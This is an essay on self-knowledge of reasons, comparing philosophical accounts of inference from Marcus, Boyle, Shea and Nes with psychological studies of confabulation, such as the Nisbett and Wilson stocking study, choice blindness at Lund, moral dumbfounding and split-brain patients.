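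This makes the view hard to connect with psychology. In a review of Marcus's book *Belief, Inference, and the Self-Conscious Mind*, Simonelli (2024) describes it as groundwork for a "depsychologized" conception of the mind, opposed to much empirically oriented work. On this view, there is no mechanism behind Ruth's awareness for a psychologist to find.

### Children and collies

Luke was probably not ascribing beliefs to himself when he worked out that Drew was behind the hedge. If inferring requires ascribing beliefs to oneself, it seems that Luke can't infer.

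Marcus expects this complaint, and thinks his opponents make the opposite mistake of under-intellectualizing human beings. He says he is not trying to describe everything that philosophers call reasoning. Border collies are much better than basset hounds at getting themselves out of trouble, but he doubts that border collies have the concept of implication. If they turned out to have it, he would be happy to include them in his account.

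This position rests on a general view about what the ability to reflect does to a mind, though it can look like winning the argument by definition. In *Additive Theories of Rationality*, Boyle (2012) calls a theory additive if it first explains perception and desire without mentioning the capacity to reflect on reasons, and then adds rational thought as a separate capacity. Burge's account of reasoning is additive in this sense. On the alternative, which Marcus calls transformational, rational thought changes what it is to believe or infer something, so we should not expect to find a common core that people share with other animals.

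The transformational view is hardest to accept for perception. According to the abstract of a talk called *Transformative Theories of Rationality*, if other animals don't perceive in precisely our sense, they don't perceive at all. It would be very odd to say that a dog can't see its food, but less odd to say that it doesn't draw conclusions, so the view may be easier to defend for inference.

Children are a harder case than dogs because they grow into reasoners of the demanding kind. Boyle thinks that young children can consider whether something is true before they can think about their own beliefs, which is one reason he says that implicit awareness needs no psychological concepts. Roessler replies that both abilities develop gradually, just as a child of 14 months can walk, but only short distances and with some help. Many two-year-olds use "I don't know" correctly, so they have some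 grasp of their own point of view. But they reason rather badly when the evidence conflicts. Shown an object that looks like one thing but is another, young children tend to settle on one answer and ignore or deny the other. Roessler concludes that children "toddle" into reasoning and reflection together.

Roessler also gives a reason why the two belong together. A competent reasoner has to be able to withhold judgment. If her evidence is finely balanced, she needs to think "I don't know", which is a thought about herself. It would be false to think instead that there is no evidence, or that the question has no answer.

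This account of how children come to know what they believe is persuasive, but it is less persuasive about how they come to know why they believe it. In the drawer studies, three-year-olds had learned what was in the drawer but often misreported how they had learned it. Roessler could say that they had only partly mastered the relevant kind of reasoning. To check this, we would need to measure their mastery without counting their ability to report how they learned something.

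### Is this an explanation?

On this view, Ruth knows why she drew her conclusion because drawing conclusions is something one does knowingly. Someone who wanted to know how Ruth can give her reason may feel that this only restates, in grander terms, the fact that she can.

Boyle adds that implicit awareness is a "conscious basis" for explicit self-knowledge. Roessler argues that this leads to a dilemma. If Ruth's implicit awareness is already knowledge *that* she believes the streets are wet, she must have the concept of belief, which Boyle says she can do without. If it is some more primitive awareness, then it is evidence, or something like evidence, from which she moves to a belief about herself. That would explain well how she knows what she believes, but it is the kind of explanation that made the expert sound like her own biographer, and it would bring Boyle's account close to the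 monitoring model.

Boyle could reply that people can grasp a concept implicitly. Michael Dummett suggested that someone who always uses "I" and "me" correctly has an implicit grasp of the nominative and the accusative, even if nobody has taught her grammar. Perhaps a small child grasps the concept of belief in a similar way. Roessler thinks this is Boyle's most promising reply but doubts that Boyle would accept it.

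Roessler prefers to give up the idea of a basis. Saying that you were implicitly aware of counting your cigarettes just means that you could have told us what you were doing, without observing yourself, and that nothing was disabling you. Likewise, Ruth's belief is "potentially reflective". Roessler denies that this appeal to a capacity for self-knowledge is empty, because the capacity comes from other capacities that Ruth needs in order to judge at all. Anyone who judges that the streets are wet opens herself to questions such as "why do you believe that?", and a person who has fully mastered judging can answer them.

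The account also explains why people sometimes lack self-knowledge, because strong motives or a disordered state of mind can interfere with the capacity to judge. And it explains why "how do you know you believe that?" sounds faintly insulting, since the question suggests that the person's judgment has gone wrong.

This account is more than redescription for beliefs, at least, but it works less well for reasons. A person who can answer "why do you believe that?" must be able to defend her belief, and the manager can defend his by telling his colleague, correctly, that the candidate's publication list is thin. He has met the demand that Roessler says comes with judging, but he is still wrong about what led him to his conclusion. To get from being able to justify one's beliefs to being able to know one's grounds, we would need Marcus's stronger claim that whenever one infers, one has the grounds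 and the conclusion in mind together.

### Room for sincere mistakes

People are, at least sometimes, sincerely wrong about why they draw a conclusion. We might expect this never to happen if drawing a conclusion included knowing why one draws it.

Marcus does not claim that people are infallible. He says that someone who weighs the evidence may be wrong to think that she came to any conclusion. He also distinguishes having an ability from being able to use it now. The man with the miserable childhood has the ability to say what he believes about it, but repression masks the ability. Some philosophers would say that the man has no such belief. Marcus grants that his argument assumes there are repressed beliefs, though he thinks that even if there were none, the beliefs a person has in mind would still be subject to rational necessity. (In *Marcus on self-conscious knowledge of belief* (Shaw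 2024), self-deception is again one of the main concerns about the claim that people necessarily know their own beliefs.)

So a defender can say that the manager never inferred anything from the accent. The accent merely put him off, and he later mistook a good reason for his own. The defender can say the same of Siegel's "Kindness", in which the clerk's manner leads you to think she is kind. You don't see that her kindness follows from her tone of voice, so you don't infer it in Marcus's sense. But if her manner still makes your judgment well or poorly grounded, the self-conscious inference view accounts for only some of the grounds on which people judge.

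The Ruth who relied on her horoscope is a more surprising case. She believes that it rained, and she accepts that rain means wet streets. If she has both in mind together, Marcus must say that she believes the streets are wet in believing that it rained, so the rain is one of her grounds. He could say instead that she hadn't put them together until her neighbour asked. But by the time she answers "because it rained", she has, and her answer is true. It would be false only as an account of what she was thinking an hour ago. On Marcus's view, it is therefore rather difficult to cite a conclusive reason sincerely and be wrong about one's *present* grounds. Lehrer would welcome this result, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks Ruth's belief still rests entirely on the horoscope.

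The hardest case for the view is the one in which Ruth was reaching for her boots. She inferred from the rain that the streets were wet, and a moment later supposed that she must have heard cars hissing past. She has nothing to repress, and neither reason is embarrassing. Marcus can't say that distraction kept her premises apart, because then she could not have made the inference. He has to say that she knew her reason as she drew the conclusion and forgot it almost at once. That is possible, since people forget things quickly when they are distracted. But an experimenter could ask people for their reasons just as they reach an easy, unembarrassing conclusion. If they still often named the wrong premise, a defender of the view would have to say either that they forget remarkably fast or that they never made an inference.

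## Could a feeling about an inference take the place of a belief about it?

Ruth was wrong about her reason when she was reaching for her boots, but when she concluded that the streets were wet, it may still have seemed to her that this conclusion followed from something. Shea thinks this impression is a feeling, of the same kind as the feeling that one knows a name one can't yet recall. He calls it a feeling of reliability and thinks a person could have it without any concept of belief, evidence or entailment.

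The feeling is easiest to notice when it is missing. Shea imagines weighing up an American president's term in office. After listing several failings, he looks for something in the president's favour, thinks that the economy grew strongly, and then finds himself thinking that the president is an idiot. He isn't free-associating, and the second thought came to him because of what the first was about, but it doesn't seem to him to follow from the first.

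Michael Dummett describes a reader of a mathematical proof who understands what each line means but at one step can't see why the next line follows. If logicians drilled her to make that step, she would be reasoning validly without appreciating that she was. An invalid step can also seem fine. Many people readily reason that if it rained, the streets are wet, and the streets are wet, so it rained. But a street-cleaning lorry could have wet them.

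### Too little and too much

On Kornblith's first-order account, reasoning is a flexible use of information. Shea objects that this distinguishes more sophisticated thinking from less, but not steps that seem to the thinker to follow from steps that don't. Dummett's reader, for example, may be a very flexible thinker and still not see how one line follows.

A second-order belief that the conclusion follows would account for the difference, but Shea thinks it demands too much of young children and animals. He isn't satisfied with Boghossian's tacit taking either, because a belief nobody is entertaining can't explain a contrast that people feel at the time. He also doubts that ordinary adults have the tacit belief, if having it means being able to state it when challenged. Someone who has never taken a philosophy class may reason well with "if" and "and" but have no idea how to justify such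 steps.

The point about timing is a good objection to a belief that is only tacit. But Boghossian also describes a vivid impression that the conclusion must be true if the premises are, which is not tacit. Shea answers that such an impression is supposed to come from understanding the concepts involved, and to concern a particular conclusion and its premises. The feeling Shea proposes is much cruder, since two simple and familiar forms of inference may produce exactly the same feeling.

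### From cue to feeling to control

Shea's model comes from research on metacognition, much of which the philosopher Joëlle Proust has interpreted. She calls metacognition procedural when a signal about a mental process helps to control that process, whether or not the thinker conceives of it as mental. Analytic metacognition requires concepts of one's own mental states, as when someone reflects that she has a poor memory for names. Proust (2019) suggests that the prefix "meta" can lead people to assume that all metacognition is analytic.

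A procedural signal starts with a cue, such as fluency (the ease with which an answer comes) or a conflict between two possible answers. The cue produces a feeling, which affects whether the person stops, checks or goes on. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the idea to the feedback loops that George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram described in 1960. In such a loop, a system compares its present state with its goal, acts to reduce the difference, and repeats this until no difference is left.

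A well-known puzzle shows how this can go wrong. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer that first comes to mind is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The ball actually costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. Someone who thinks of "10 cents" easily will tend to feel that it is right and move on, while someone who half-notices that the prices don't add up may feel uneasy and do the sum.

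Ackerman and Thompson (2017) treat the question of when people stop to think as a question about metacognition. On Thompson's account, a quick, automatic process produces both an answer and a feeling of rightness about it. Researchers study this feeling by giving people a problem, such as choosing which of several conclusions follows from two premises. They then ask how confident people are in their answer, or see whether they take a chance to reconsider it. Shea reports that the more strongly a first answer feels right, the less people go on to think about the problem. The feeling depends largely on how easily the answer came to mind, and is an imperfect guide to whether the answer is correct.

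These results fit the idea that the feeling controls further thinking, but they don't establish it. The fluency of an easy answer might both make it feel right and leave people with little to think about. Evidence about conflict helps a little. Wim De Neys and colleagues found signs, such as lower confidence or a change in skin conductance, that people register a clash between an intuitive answer and the one logic supports, even when they give the intuitive answer.

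More recent work treats this monitoring as continuous. Ball and Richardson (2025), in *Metareasoning*, list starting new strategies and ending failing ones as forms of control. *Progressing the Development of a Collaborative Metareasoning Framework* says that, in Ackerman and Thompson's framework, someone who is confident partway through a problem will probably continue with the same approach. This is sensible if her approach is right, but if she has already settled on 10 cents, it will keep her from finding the mistake.

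### Toddlers who ask for help

If these signals require no concepts of mental states, creatures without such concepts should be able to use them. In an experiment by Louise Goupil and colleagues, 20-month-olds had to remember where a toy was and could turn to a caregiver for help. They did so selectively, when they could not remember where it was. Children of that age do not yet talk about their mental states.

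Frances Balcomb and LouAnn Gerken gave three-year-olds a memory task in which they could accept or decline each trial. The children later had to answer the declined trials too, and they did better on the trials they had accepted, so their choices reflected what they remembered. In another study, three-year-olds accepted and skipped trials sensibly even if they failed the standard tests of understanding that someone can have a false belief.

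Results of this kind matter to the dispute about where metacognition comes from. Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2009), in *Metacognition is prior*, agree with Carruthers that evidence of metacognition in species that can't read minds would strongly favour their view. Critics of the early animal experiments argued that the animals might have learned which responses brought rewards, and computer simulations showed that such learning could produce the same behaviour. Later experiments separated an animal's answer from its decision whether to answer. In rats sorting smells, activity in the orbitofrontal cortex tracked how uncertain the decision was and did not depend on recent rewards.

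The evidence for some kind of monitoring without mindreading therefore seems fairly good. But Shea concedes that nobody has firmly established that the signals are feelings, particularly in animals. More importantly, these studies are about memory and perception. A toddler who can't remember where a toy is isn't assessing a step from a premise to a conclusion. Her behaviour makes it more credible that reasoners could monitor their inferences without thinking about them, but it doesn't show that anyone does.

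### A feeling about the step

Thompson's feeling of rightness is not quite what Shea needs either, because it attaches to the conclusion. A person can reason impeccably from odd premises to an absurd conclusion and feel that the conclusion is wrong. Shea's feeling would attach to the step. He suggests comparing two inferences about coloured cards:

- If the card is green at the top, it is red at the bottom. It is green at the top. So it is red at the bottom.
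- If the card is blue at the top, it is yellow at the bottom. It is not yellow at the bottom. So it is not blue at the top.

Both are valid, but most people find the inference about the green card easier, and Shea thinks its conclusion seems to follow more straightforwardly. Henry Markovits and colleagues found that people generally have less confidence in inferences like the one about the blue card, and that a conclusion feels more right when it follows validly. According to Shea, this is because the feeling about the step contributes to the feeling about the conclusion.

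Perhaps it does, but the results don't require separate feelings about the step and the conclusion, because the ease of the step could directly raise people's confidence in the conclusion. An experimenter could test for two feelings by giving people valid arguments for absurd conclusions and asking them to quickly rate both the step and the conclusion. If people still found the step compelling, that would support Shea. But anyone who can rate a step already has some concept of one thing following from another, so the rating might reflect a judgment rather than the simpler feeling.

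Shea has a plausible account of how the feeling could come to track reliability. The feeling would weaken if a form of inference led to contradictions or failed expectations, or if other people objected to it. Arthur Prior's invented word "tonk" shows how quickly this could happen. From any sentence *p* you may infer "*p* tonk *q*", and from "*p* tonk *q*" you may infer *q*. So Ruth could go from "it rained" to "it rained tonk the streets are dry", and then to "the streets are dry". She would soon contradict herself, and would never come to feel that such steps were reliable.

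The account also covers steps that are not logically valid. Someone may go directly from "that is a whale" to "that is a mammal" without a further premise about whales, and because this step never leads her to a false conclusion, it comes to feel reliable. Ruth's inference from the rain to the streets looks similar. Her premise activates a habit of thought, and using the habit produces the feeling of reliability. That feeling affects how firmly she accepts the conclusion and whether she checks it. Carroll's regress does not arise, because the feeling isn't a premise. Ruth also doesn't need a second feeling to confirm the first. Shea thinks the feeling only has to be accurate often enough to be useful.

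Dummett's reader is an awkward example for this account. If practice and approval make a step feel reliable, enough drilling should give her the feeling she lacked. She would then get through the proof easily but still not see *why* the line follows. Shea could consistently reply that she now has a sense of following without understanding, and he counts it a merit of his view that one can occur without the other. But the reader in the original example seems to have lacked understanding, which a feeling of reliability doesn't supply.

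Approval can also mislead. When people choose between two answers, they tend to choose the more popular one faster and more confidently, even when it is wrong. So if everyone in a seminar makes the same bad inference, it may feel reliable to all of them.

### A system or a set of tricks?

Fletcher and Carruthers (2012), in *Metacognition and reasoning*, doubt that evolution gave people a special system for monitoring their reasoning. They describe the ability as "a cobbled-together skill", made up of ways of managing one's thinking that people work out for themselves or learn from others. One person may learn to do every sum twice, another to sleep on a big decision, and a student may discover that the obvious answer in a multiple-choice test is often a trap. Together, these habits do roughly what a purpose-built system would do. According to the survey article *Metacognition*, Fletcher and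 Carruthers also think that people guide their reasoning by applying to themselves the ability they use to understand other minds.

This partly agrees with Shea's view. In an online exchange with Proust, Carruthers (2011) accepted that some self-management relies on cues such as feelings of fluency. Shea thinks that experience shapes the feeling of reliability and that other people's reactions may matter most. *Knowing Ourselves Together* takes a position in between, on which infants may inherit a basic capacity for implicit metacognition, while people develop the explicit kind mainly through cultural learning.

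Both sides also have good reason to expect something quick and approximate. Someone deciding whether to buy popcorn at the cinema could recall the last time she had it, imagine the queue, or compare prices. It wouldn't make sense for her to calculate which of these is most worth doing, because the calculation would take longer than any of them. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* points out that finding the best way to think takes so much computation that a founder of rational meta-reasoning eventually abandoned the approach. A feeling of ease or a habit would be a substitute that takes little computation.

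It is still disputed whether any signal has the function of tracking how reliable one's inferences are. There is some evidence of a dedicated mechanism for perception, since intervening on particular neural processes changes how confident people say they are about what they saw. Shea cites no comparable evidence for inference. For now, a general sensitivity to fluency and some learned habits seem enough to explain how people control their reasoning. A reasoner could still have the sense of following that interests Shea, but that sense might be ordinary fluency rather than a special feeling about inferences.

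### The car in the driveway

Nes gives a richer account of what it is like to draw a conclusion, starting with a real case. A firefighter led his crew to the back of a burning house and hosed what seemed to be the source of the fire. The water didn't have the effect he expected, and he noticed that it was getting very hot and very quiet. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out, a decision he credited to a sixth sense. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the fire had been in the basement.

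The firefighter was aware of the heat, the quiet and the water, which seem to have prompted his judgment, but he did not realize that they had anything to do with the danger. By contrast, suppose that Nes sees his partner's car in the driveway and concludes that she is home. He would immediately give the car as his reason, and he would learn nothing new if someone told him that the car was a sign that she was home.

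Nes thinks that in such a case one has a sense of the car's presence as *meaning* that she is home, much as smoke means fire. Paul Grice called this natural meaning, and it requires that what is meant be true. Smoke doesn't mean that there is a fire if nothing is burning, whereas three rings of a bell may mean that a bus is full even when the conductor has made a mistake. According to Nes, this sense is as immediate as hearing what someone has said in one's own language. It usually stays in the background while one attends to the conclusion.

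In support of this, Nes points to how people criticise inferences. If someone says that Clinton is visiting Iowa, so she'll run, a friend might object that her visiting Iowa doesn't mean that she'll run. The speaker can't sensibly agree with the friend and then draw the same conclusion again. Another example is a lottery ticket with a 0.99999 chance of losing. Those odds strongly support the claim that the ticket will lose, but people are reluctant to conclude flatly that it will, and just as reluctant to say that the odds *mean* that it will. Their reluctance to draw the conclusion would be harder to explain if drawing it involved only the thought that the premises support it.

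Nes deliberately leaves out reasoning that merely makes someone more confident, so his account doesn't cover a person who sees wet streets and thinks that it probably rained. But the sense of meaning he describes concerns the car as well as the conclusion, which would explain why someone who has it can say that she was going by the car. Shea's account can't explain this, because a feeling of reliability concerns only the step, whatever that step is.

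Even so, a sense of meaning may not be enough for people to know their grounds. If Ruth relied on her horoscope, she might well still sense the rain as meaning that the streets are wet. Nes claims that people who consciously infer something have such a sense, but not that everyone who has the sense has made the inference. So Ruth could mistake her grounds by relying on this sense, just as she could by looking for good reasons.

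### Sound, but from what?

Shea could reply that he never set out to explain how people know their grounds. He assumes that they sometimes do, since he says that stopping to reflect on an inference depends on being aware of the conclusion and of the grounds on which one reached it. The feeling may prompt such reflection, but something else has to make people aware of their grounds.

Even if Ruth has a feeling of reliability as she draws her conclusion and remembers what she was thinking just before, she couldn't tell which thought had led to the conclusion if she had also just had her idle thought about passing cars. The feeling was about the step from the rain only because that step produced it, and she can't tell this from the feeling itself.

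The feeling might even make Ruth's mistake more convincing. Inferring that the streets are wet from the hiss of passing cars is as easy and familiar as inferring it from rain. When she supposes that she must have heard the cars and runs through that inference, it should feel just as reliable as the one she really made. The manager would be in a similar position when he found the thin publication list, because he could easily conclude from it that the candidate isn't good enough.

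If people rely on this feeling when they explain themselves, their confidence in a stated reason should depend much more on how smoothly the conclusion follows from it than on whether it was their actual reason. They should be quite sure of a reason that played no part in their thinking if it makes a neat argument, and hesitant about their actual reason if the argument is clumsy.

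## When do people give reasons that did not move them?

If the accounts of how people know their reasons predict different mistakes, it helps to know what mistakes people make. The best-known collection is in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, where the social psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. On this view, people explain a response by judging what would plausibly cause it. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there has asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, and then checked only that the guests weren't people he strongly dislikes.

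### Stockings, cords and detergent

Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and, in what they presented as a consumer survey, asked 52 passers-by which pair was of the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, nobody mentioned its position. When the interviewer asked directly whether position had made a difference, almost everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance.

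But a pair's position is no reason to think it is better made. Someone who asks why you think these stockings are the best presumably wants to know what is good about them, and being on the right doesn't make stockings any better. The position is a mere cause, like the processing in Ruth's eardrums, so people who didn't mention it weren't leaving out one of their grounds. They were wrong to deny that it had influenced them, but that is a mistake about causes in general.

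The shoppers may still have given the reasons that moved them. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that shoppers tend to hold off choosing the first things they see in favour of later ones. Suppose a woman reaches the last pair, is ready to settle, and finds that the knit looks finer. It can't be finer, but she may well have chosen that pair because it looked finer to her. She would then know her reason but not what made the knit look that way. Another woman might give the same reason without having noticed anything about the knit until the interviewer asked, and she would be confabulating. The interviewers asked for reasons only after people had chosen, so the results don't distinguish these two cases.

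*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related objection that sceptics have tested introspection on the causes of a decision process when they should have tested it on the process itself. This seems a fair criticism of the stocking study, but it is less helpful for grounds in general, because on most accounts a person's grounds are among the causes of her judgment.

An older experiment by Norman Maier, which Nisbett and Wilson also discuss, is harder to dismiss. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together, but the cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. One solution is to tie a weight to a cord and set it swinging. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually put a cord in motion, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third said that the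 moving cord had helped them. Maier had also shown some people a useless hint beforehand, a weight twirling on a cord. Everyone in this group credited the useless hint and denied that the moving cord had played any part.

These people knew about both hints but were wrong about which had given them the idea. This looks like a failure of link awareness, like Ruth's when she reached for her boots, but what gives someone an idea need not be her reason for thinking it will work. One participant said he had realised that the cord would swing if he tied a weight to it. That was a good reason to expect the plan to work, and probably his actual reason, whatever had made him think of pendulums.

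In one study, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such word pairs, the intended answer rose from 10% to 20% of responses. The students explained that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. If the word came to them by association, they had no reason for giving it and should have said so.

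### What a stranger would have said

For their more general argument, Nisbett and Wilson compare people's explanations with outsiders' guesses. In an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, women read a long file about a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied whether the file said that she was attractive, had an outstanding academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether readers expected to meet her.

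The readers rated how much they liked her and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, and then said how each factor had influenced each rating. Other women, the observers, saw no file. They only answered questions such as how someone's being attractive would affect how much they liked her. Nisbett and Wilson report these correlations:

| Judgment | Readers' reports with observers' guesses | Readers' reports with actual effects |
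|---|---|---|
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 |
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

The readers did very well on intelligence, but the observers did just as well (.98). Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups relied on the same ideas about what influences people, and that these ideas happen to be right about judgments of intelligence because the culture has clear standards for what should count. They propose that a correct report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has a general description of the case. This is a good test, and close to the one for privileged access.

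In a reply published the following year, Smith and Miller object that Nisbett and Wilson define causes in a way that makes them impossible for a participant to observe. The effect of the spilled coffee under this definition is the difference between the average rating from readers who were told about it and the average from readers who weren't. Each reader saw only one version of the file, so she could not observe this difference. She might know that the coffee had put her off without knowing how much more she would have liked the applicant otherwise.

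Smith and Miller also criticise the statistics, and when they reanalysed the data they found clear evidence that the readers had some access to what had influenced them. The correlations compare averages, which can hide differences between readers. Suppose half the readers find the spilled coffee endearing, the other half find it irritating, and all of them say so. Their reports will average out to no effect, so an observer who guesses that the coffee makes no difference will match the average exactly but be wrong about every reader. Each correlation also rests on only five points, one for each factor, so one odd result could change it a great deal.

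Averaging doesn't fully explain the mismatch, though, because accurate individual reports of what affected the readers' liking should have averaged out to something near the true effects, and they did not. The readers presumably remembered the coffee and the car accident, so any failure here was in link awareness.

It is also unclear whether the observers were applying a theory. They were predicting their own reactions, and may have done so by imagining meeting an attractive applicant and noticing how they felt. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argue that relying on the resemblance between observers and participants confounds the test. They also think people's sense of what the experimenter expected could have shaped the answers. Nisbett and Wilson had conceded that people might deny the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

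Peter White came to think that Nisbett and Wilson's original claim could not be tested. In a passage that Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) quote in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, he points out that nobody has satisfactorily distinguished a mental process from its products. An accurate report also does not show that the person had access to the process, because people without access may guess correctly. He thought that refining the tests further was "likely to prove an empty methodological exercise". White had earlier claimed to refute Nisbett and Wilson with his own experiment, and had suggested that people report more accurately when they remember the events. Sprangers and colleagues (1987) reanalysed his data in *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* and found no evidence for that suggestion.

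### Defending the wrong face

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), at Lund University in Sweden, found a way to catch individuals giving false reasons without comparing averages. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, they showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed the person the chosen photograph and asked them to explain the choice. Three times, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

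People noticed only 46 of the 354 switches (13%) at the time. The total rose to at most 26% when the experimenters questioned everyone afterwards and counted even people who also picked out photographs that had not been switched. People who had unlimited time to choose noticed more often, but switches between dissimilar faces were no easier to spot. The Lund group calls this effect choice blindness.

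Those who missed the switch explained why they preferred a face they had turned down. Independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as those for real choices. Some people cited a feature that only the wrong face had. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say he chose her for her dark hair. Others praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn, so they were evidently still thinking of the face they had chosen. In the 2006 study, Johansson and colleagues tested 80 new people, who detected 27.5% of the switches. A computer analysis of 391 explanations found very few differences in wording between the real and the switched choices, even though the experimenter had encouraged some people to keep talking for up to a minute.

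The Lund group mentions a radical reading on which people usually confabulate, even about their real choices. This doesn't follow from the similarity between explanations of real and switched choices. Someone explaining why she chose a face will naturally look at it and describe what is attractive about it. If she did choose that face, those features probably helped attract her. Switching the photographs makes this method give a false answer, but that doesn't make it unreliable for real choices.

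James Moore and Patrick Haggard pointed out that people may notice a switch and say nothing, and some probably did. But the experimenters gave people several chances to report a switch, and many were surprised to learn of it, or even refused to believe it.

### Ignorance of reasons or a lapse of memory?

Participants in these experiments clearly didn't know which photograph they had chosen. A participant believes she picked the photograph in her hand, so it is quite sensible for her to look for her reasons in it.

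A later experiment suggests that people work out which face they chose partly from where their hand seemed to go. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, had 80 people choose between faces on a screen by moving a cursor. When the computer swapped the faces, people accepted the wrong one 77% of the time. In other trials, the computer dragged the cursor to the wrong side and then showed the face they had wanted. They rejected it 59% of the time, apparently because their hand had seemed to go to the wrong place. When they later chose between the same two faces, they were less likely to pick the one they had originally preferred.

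Memory also matters when people choose from a lineup. In a study reported in *This is the person you selected* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014), pedestrians picked someone out of a lineup, and the experimenters then presented a different person as their choice. At the time, 68.3% did not report the change, and 39.8% still had not noticed it when they answered questions afterwards. Those who had identified the right person were more likely to notice the change.

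Even so, forgetting which photograph they chose can't explain all of people's mistaken reasons. In the card trick, the photograph was out of sight for about two seconds. Someone who clearly remembered choosing a woman for her smile ought to have been startled to receive a photograph of a woman who wasn't smiling. So most people either never had such a definite reason, forgot it very quickly, or didn't consult it. Defenders of the self-conscious inference view could reasonably reply that finding a face attractive isn't an inference, and that many people may simply have liked one face more.

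The results might differ when people do have reasons they can state. McLaughlin and Somerville (2013), in *Choice Blindness in Financial Decision Making*, used pensions and investments instead of faces. Of the answers from people who missed the switch, 62% still fitted the person's original preference, and only 20% implied that the preference had changed significantly. Many of these people seem to have still wanted their original choice and not noticed that they hadn't got it. Little is known about why people catch some switches and miss others, as Vogel says in a thesis from Lund, so it would be premature to generalise from this result.

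### Julie and Mark

Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy interviewed thirty students about several stories, without tricking them, and argued with whatever the students said. They circulated the study in 2000 but never published it in a journal. In the most famous story, a brother and sister, Mark and Julie, have sex once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards.

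Most students said this was wrong. If they mentioned birth defects or emotional harm, the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out. Many then gave up the reason but kept the judgment, and some said they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong. Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding, and concluded that an intuition had produced the judgment and the reasons came later. If so, link awareness failed, because the students mistook the danger of inbreeding, which is real, for their reason for condemning Julie and Mark.

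Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman (2015) doubted that people had run out of reasons. They found that many did not believe the story's assurances that nobody would be harmed, while others thought that breaking a moral norm was wrong in itself. Once the researchers excluded everyone who accepted either reason, the rate of dumbfounding was no longer significantly above zero. A student who thinks Julie will regret it has a reason to object, whatever the story says, and may stop giving that reason only because the interviewer won't allow it.

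Cillian McHugh and colleagues had meanwhile reproduced the effect, both in interviews and on a computer, where people could select a statement that the act was wrong but that they could not think of a reason. In 2020 they replied to Royzman, rightly arguing that agreeing with a reason when an experimenter offers it doesn't show that one's judgment rests on it. The Ruth who relied on her horoscope would also agree that rain is a good reason to think that the streets are wet. McHugh and colleagues therefore excluded people only if they had both agreed with a reason and mentioned it themselves, and in two further studies only if they also applied it consistently to other cases. Few people met the strictest standard, so few were excluded, and the studies again found dumbfounding.

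But this standard seems too strict, since people can be moved by a reason that they apply inconsistently. A student who enjoys watching boxing might still condemn Julie and Mark because someone could get hurt. Together, the two sets of studies show how hard it is to find out someone's reason for a judgment, even when she is willing to discuss it at length. The students who admitted that they had no reason weren't confabulating in saying so.

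### A shovel for the chicken shed

The most striking false explanations come from patients whose surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to control severe epilepsy. In these patients, each hemisphere receives what appears on the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand. Usually only the left hemisphere can speak.

Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient, a teenager known as P.S., two pictures at once. His left hemisphere saw a chicken claw and his right hemisphere saw a snowy scene. They then asked him to point to related pictures, and he chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Presumably he had chosen the shovel because of the snow.

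Premise awareness failed here because P.S.'s left hemisphere, which did the talking, had never received the picture of the snow. It could not have known that the snow led to the shovel. Gazzaniga proposed that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that tries to make sense of what the person does. NEJM Clinician mentions this hypothesis when introducing the Lund photographs, but the two findings are less similar than that suggests, because the people at Lund had seen both faces perfectly well.

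Very few people have had this operation, and only some of them have a right hemisphere that understands the task well enough to choose a matching picture. Years of epilepsy may also have changed how their brains work, so we can't tell how typical P.S. was, even of other patients. His answer does show that someone can explain his own action fluently and wrongly without sensing that anything is missing. But a monitoring theorist wouldn't expect him to report the snow, since the surgeons had cut the connection a monitor would need. A person who invents an explanation when he lacks information might still report his reasons correctly when he has it.

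### Sure of oneself

P.S. reportedly stated the chicken-shed explanation as plain fact. Healthy people can be just as confident when they are wrong. In the first Lund study, 84% of those who had missed every switch said they would have noticed such a trick. In the cursor experiment, people who rejected the face they had originally wanted were very confident that they preferred the other one.

Emily Pronin calls a wider form of this confidence the introspection illusion. People give great weight to their own introspection when they judge themselves but little weight to other people's, even when they can read a detailed account of what the others found. This finding does not show how often either party is right.

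Nisbett and Wilson suggest that the illusion arises partly because people know a great deal about themselves that observers don't, such as what they are feeling and paying attention to, and mistake this for knowledge of how their minds work. An acquaintance of theirs claimed to know exactly how he had remembered his mother's maiden name. He said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. This doesn't explain how he remembered his uncle's surname, so Nisbett and Wilson say he had reported an intermediate result, not the process.

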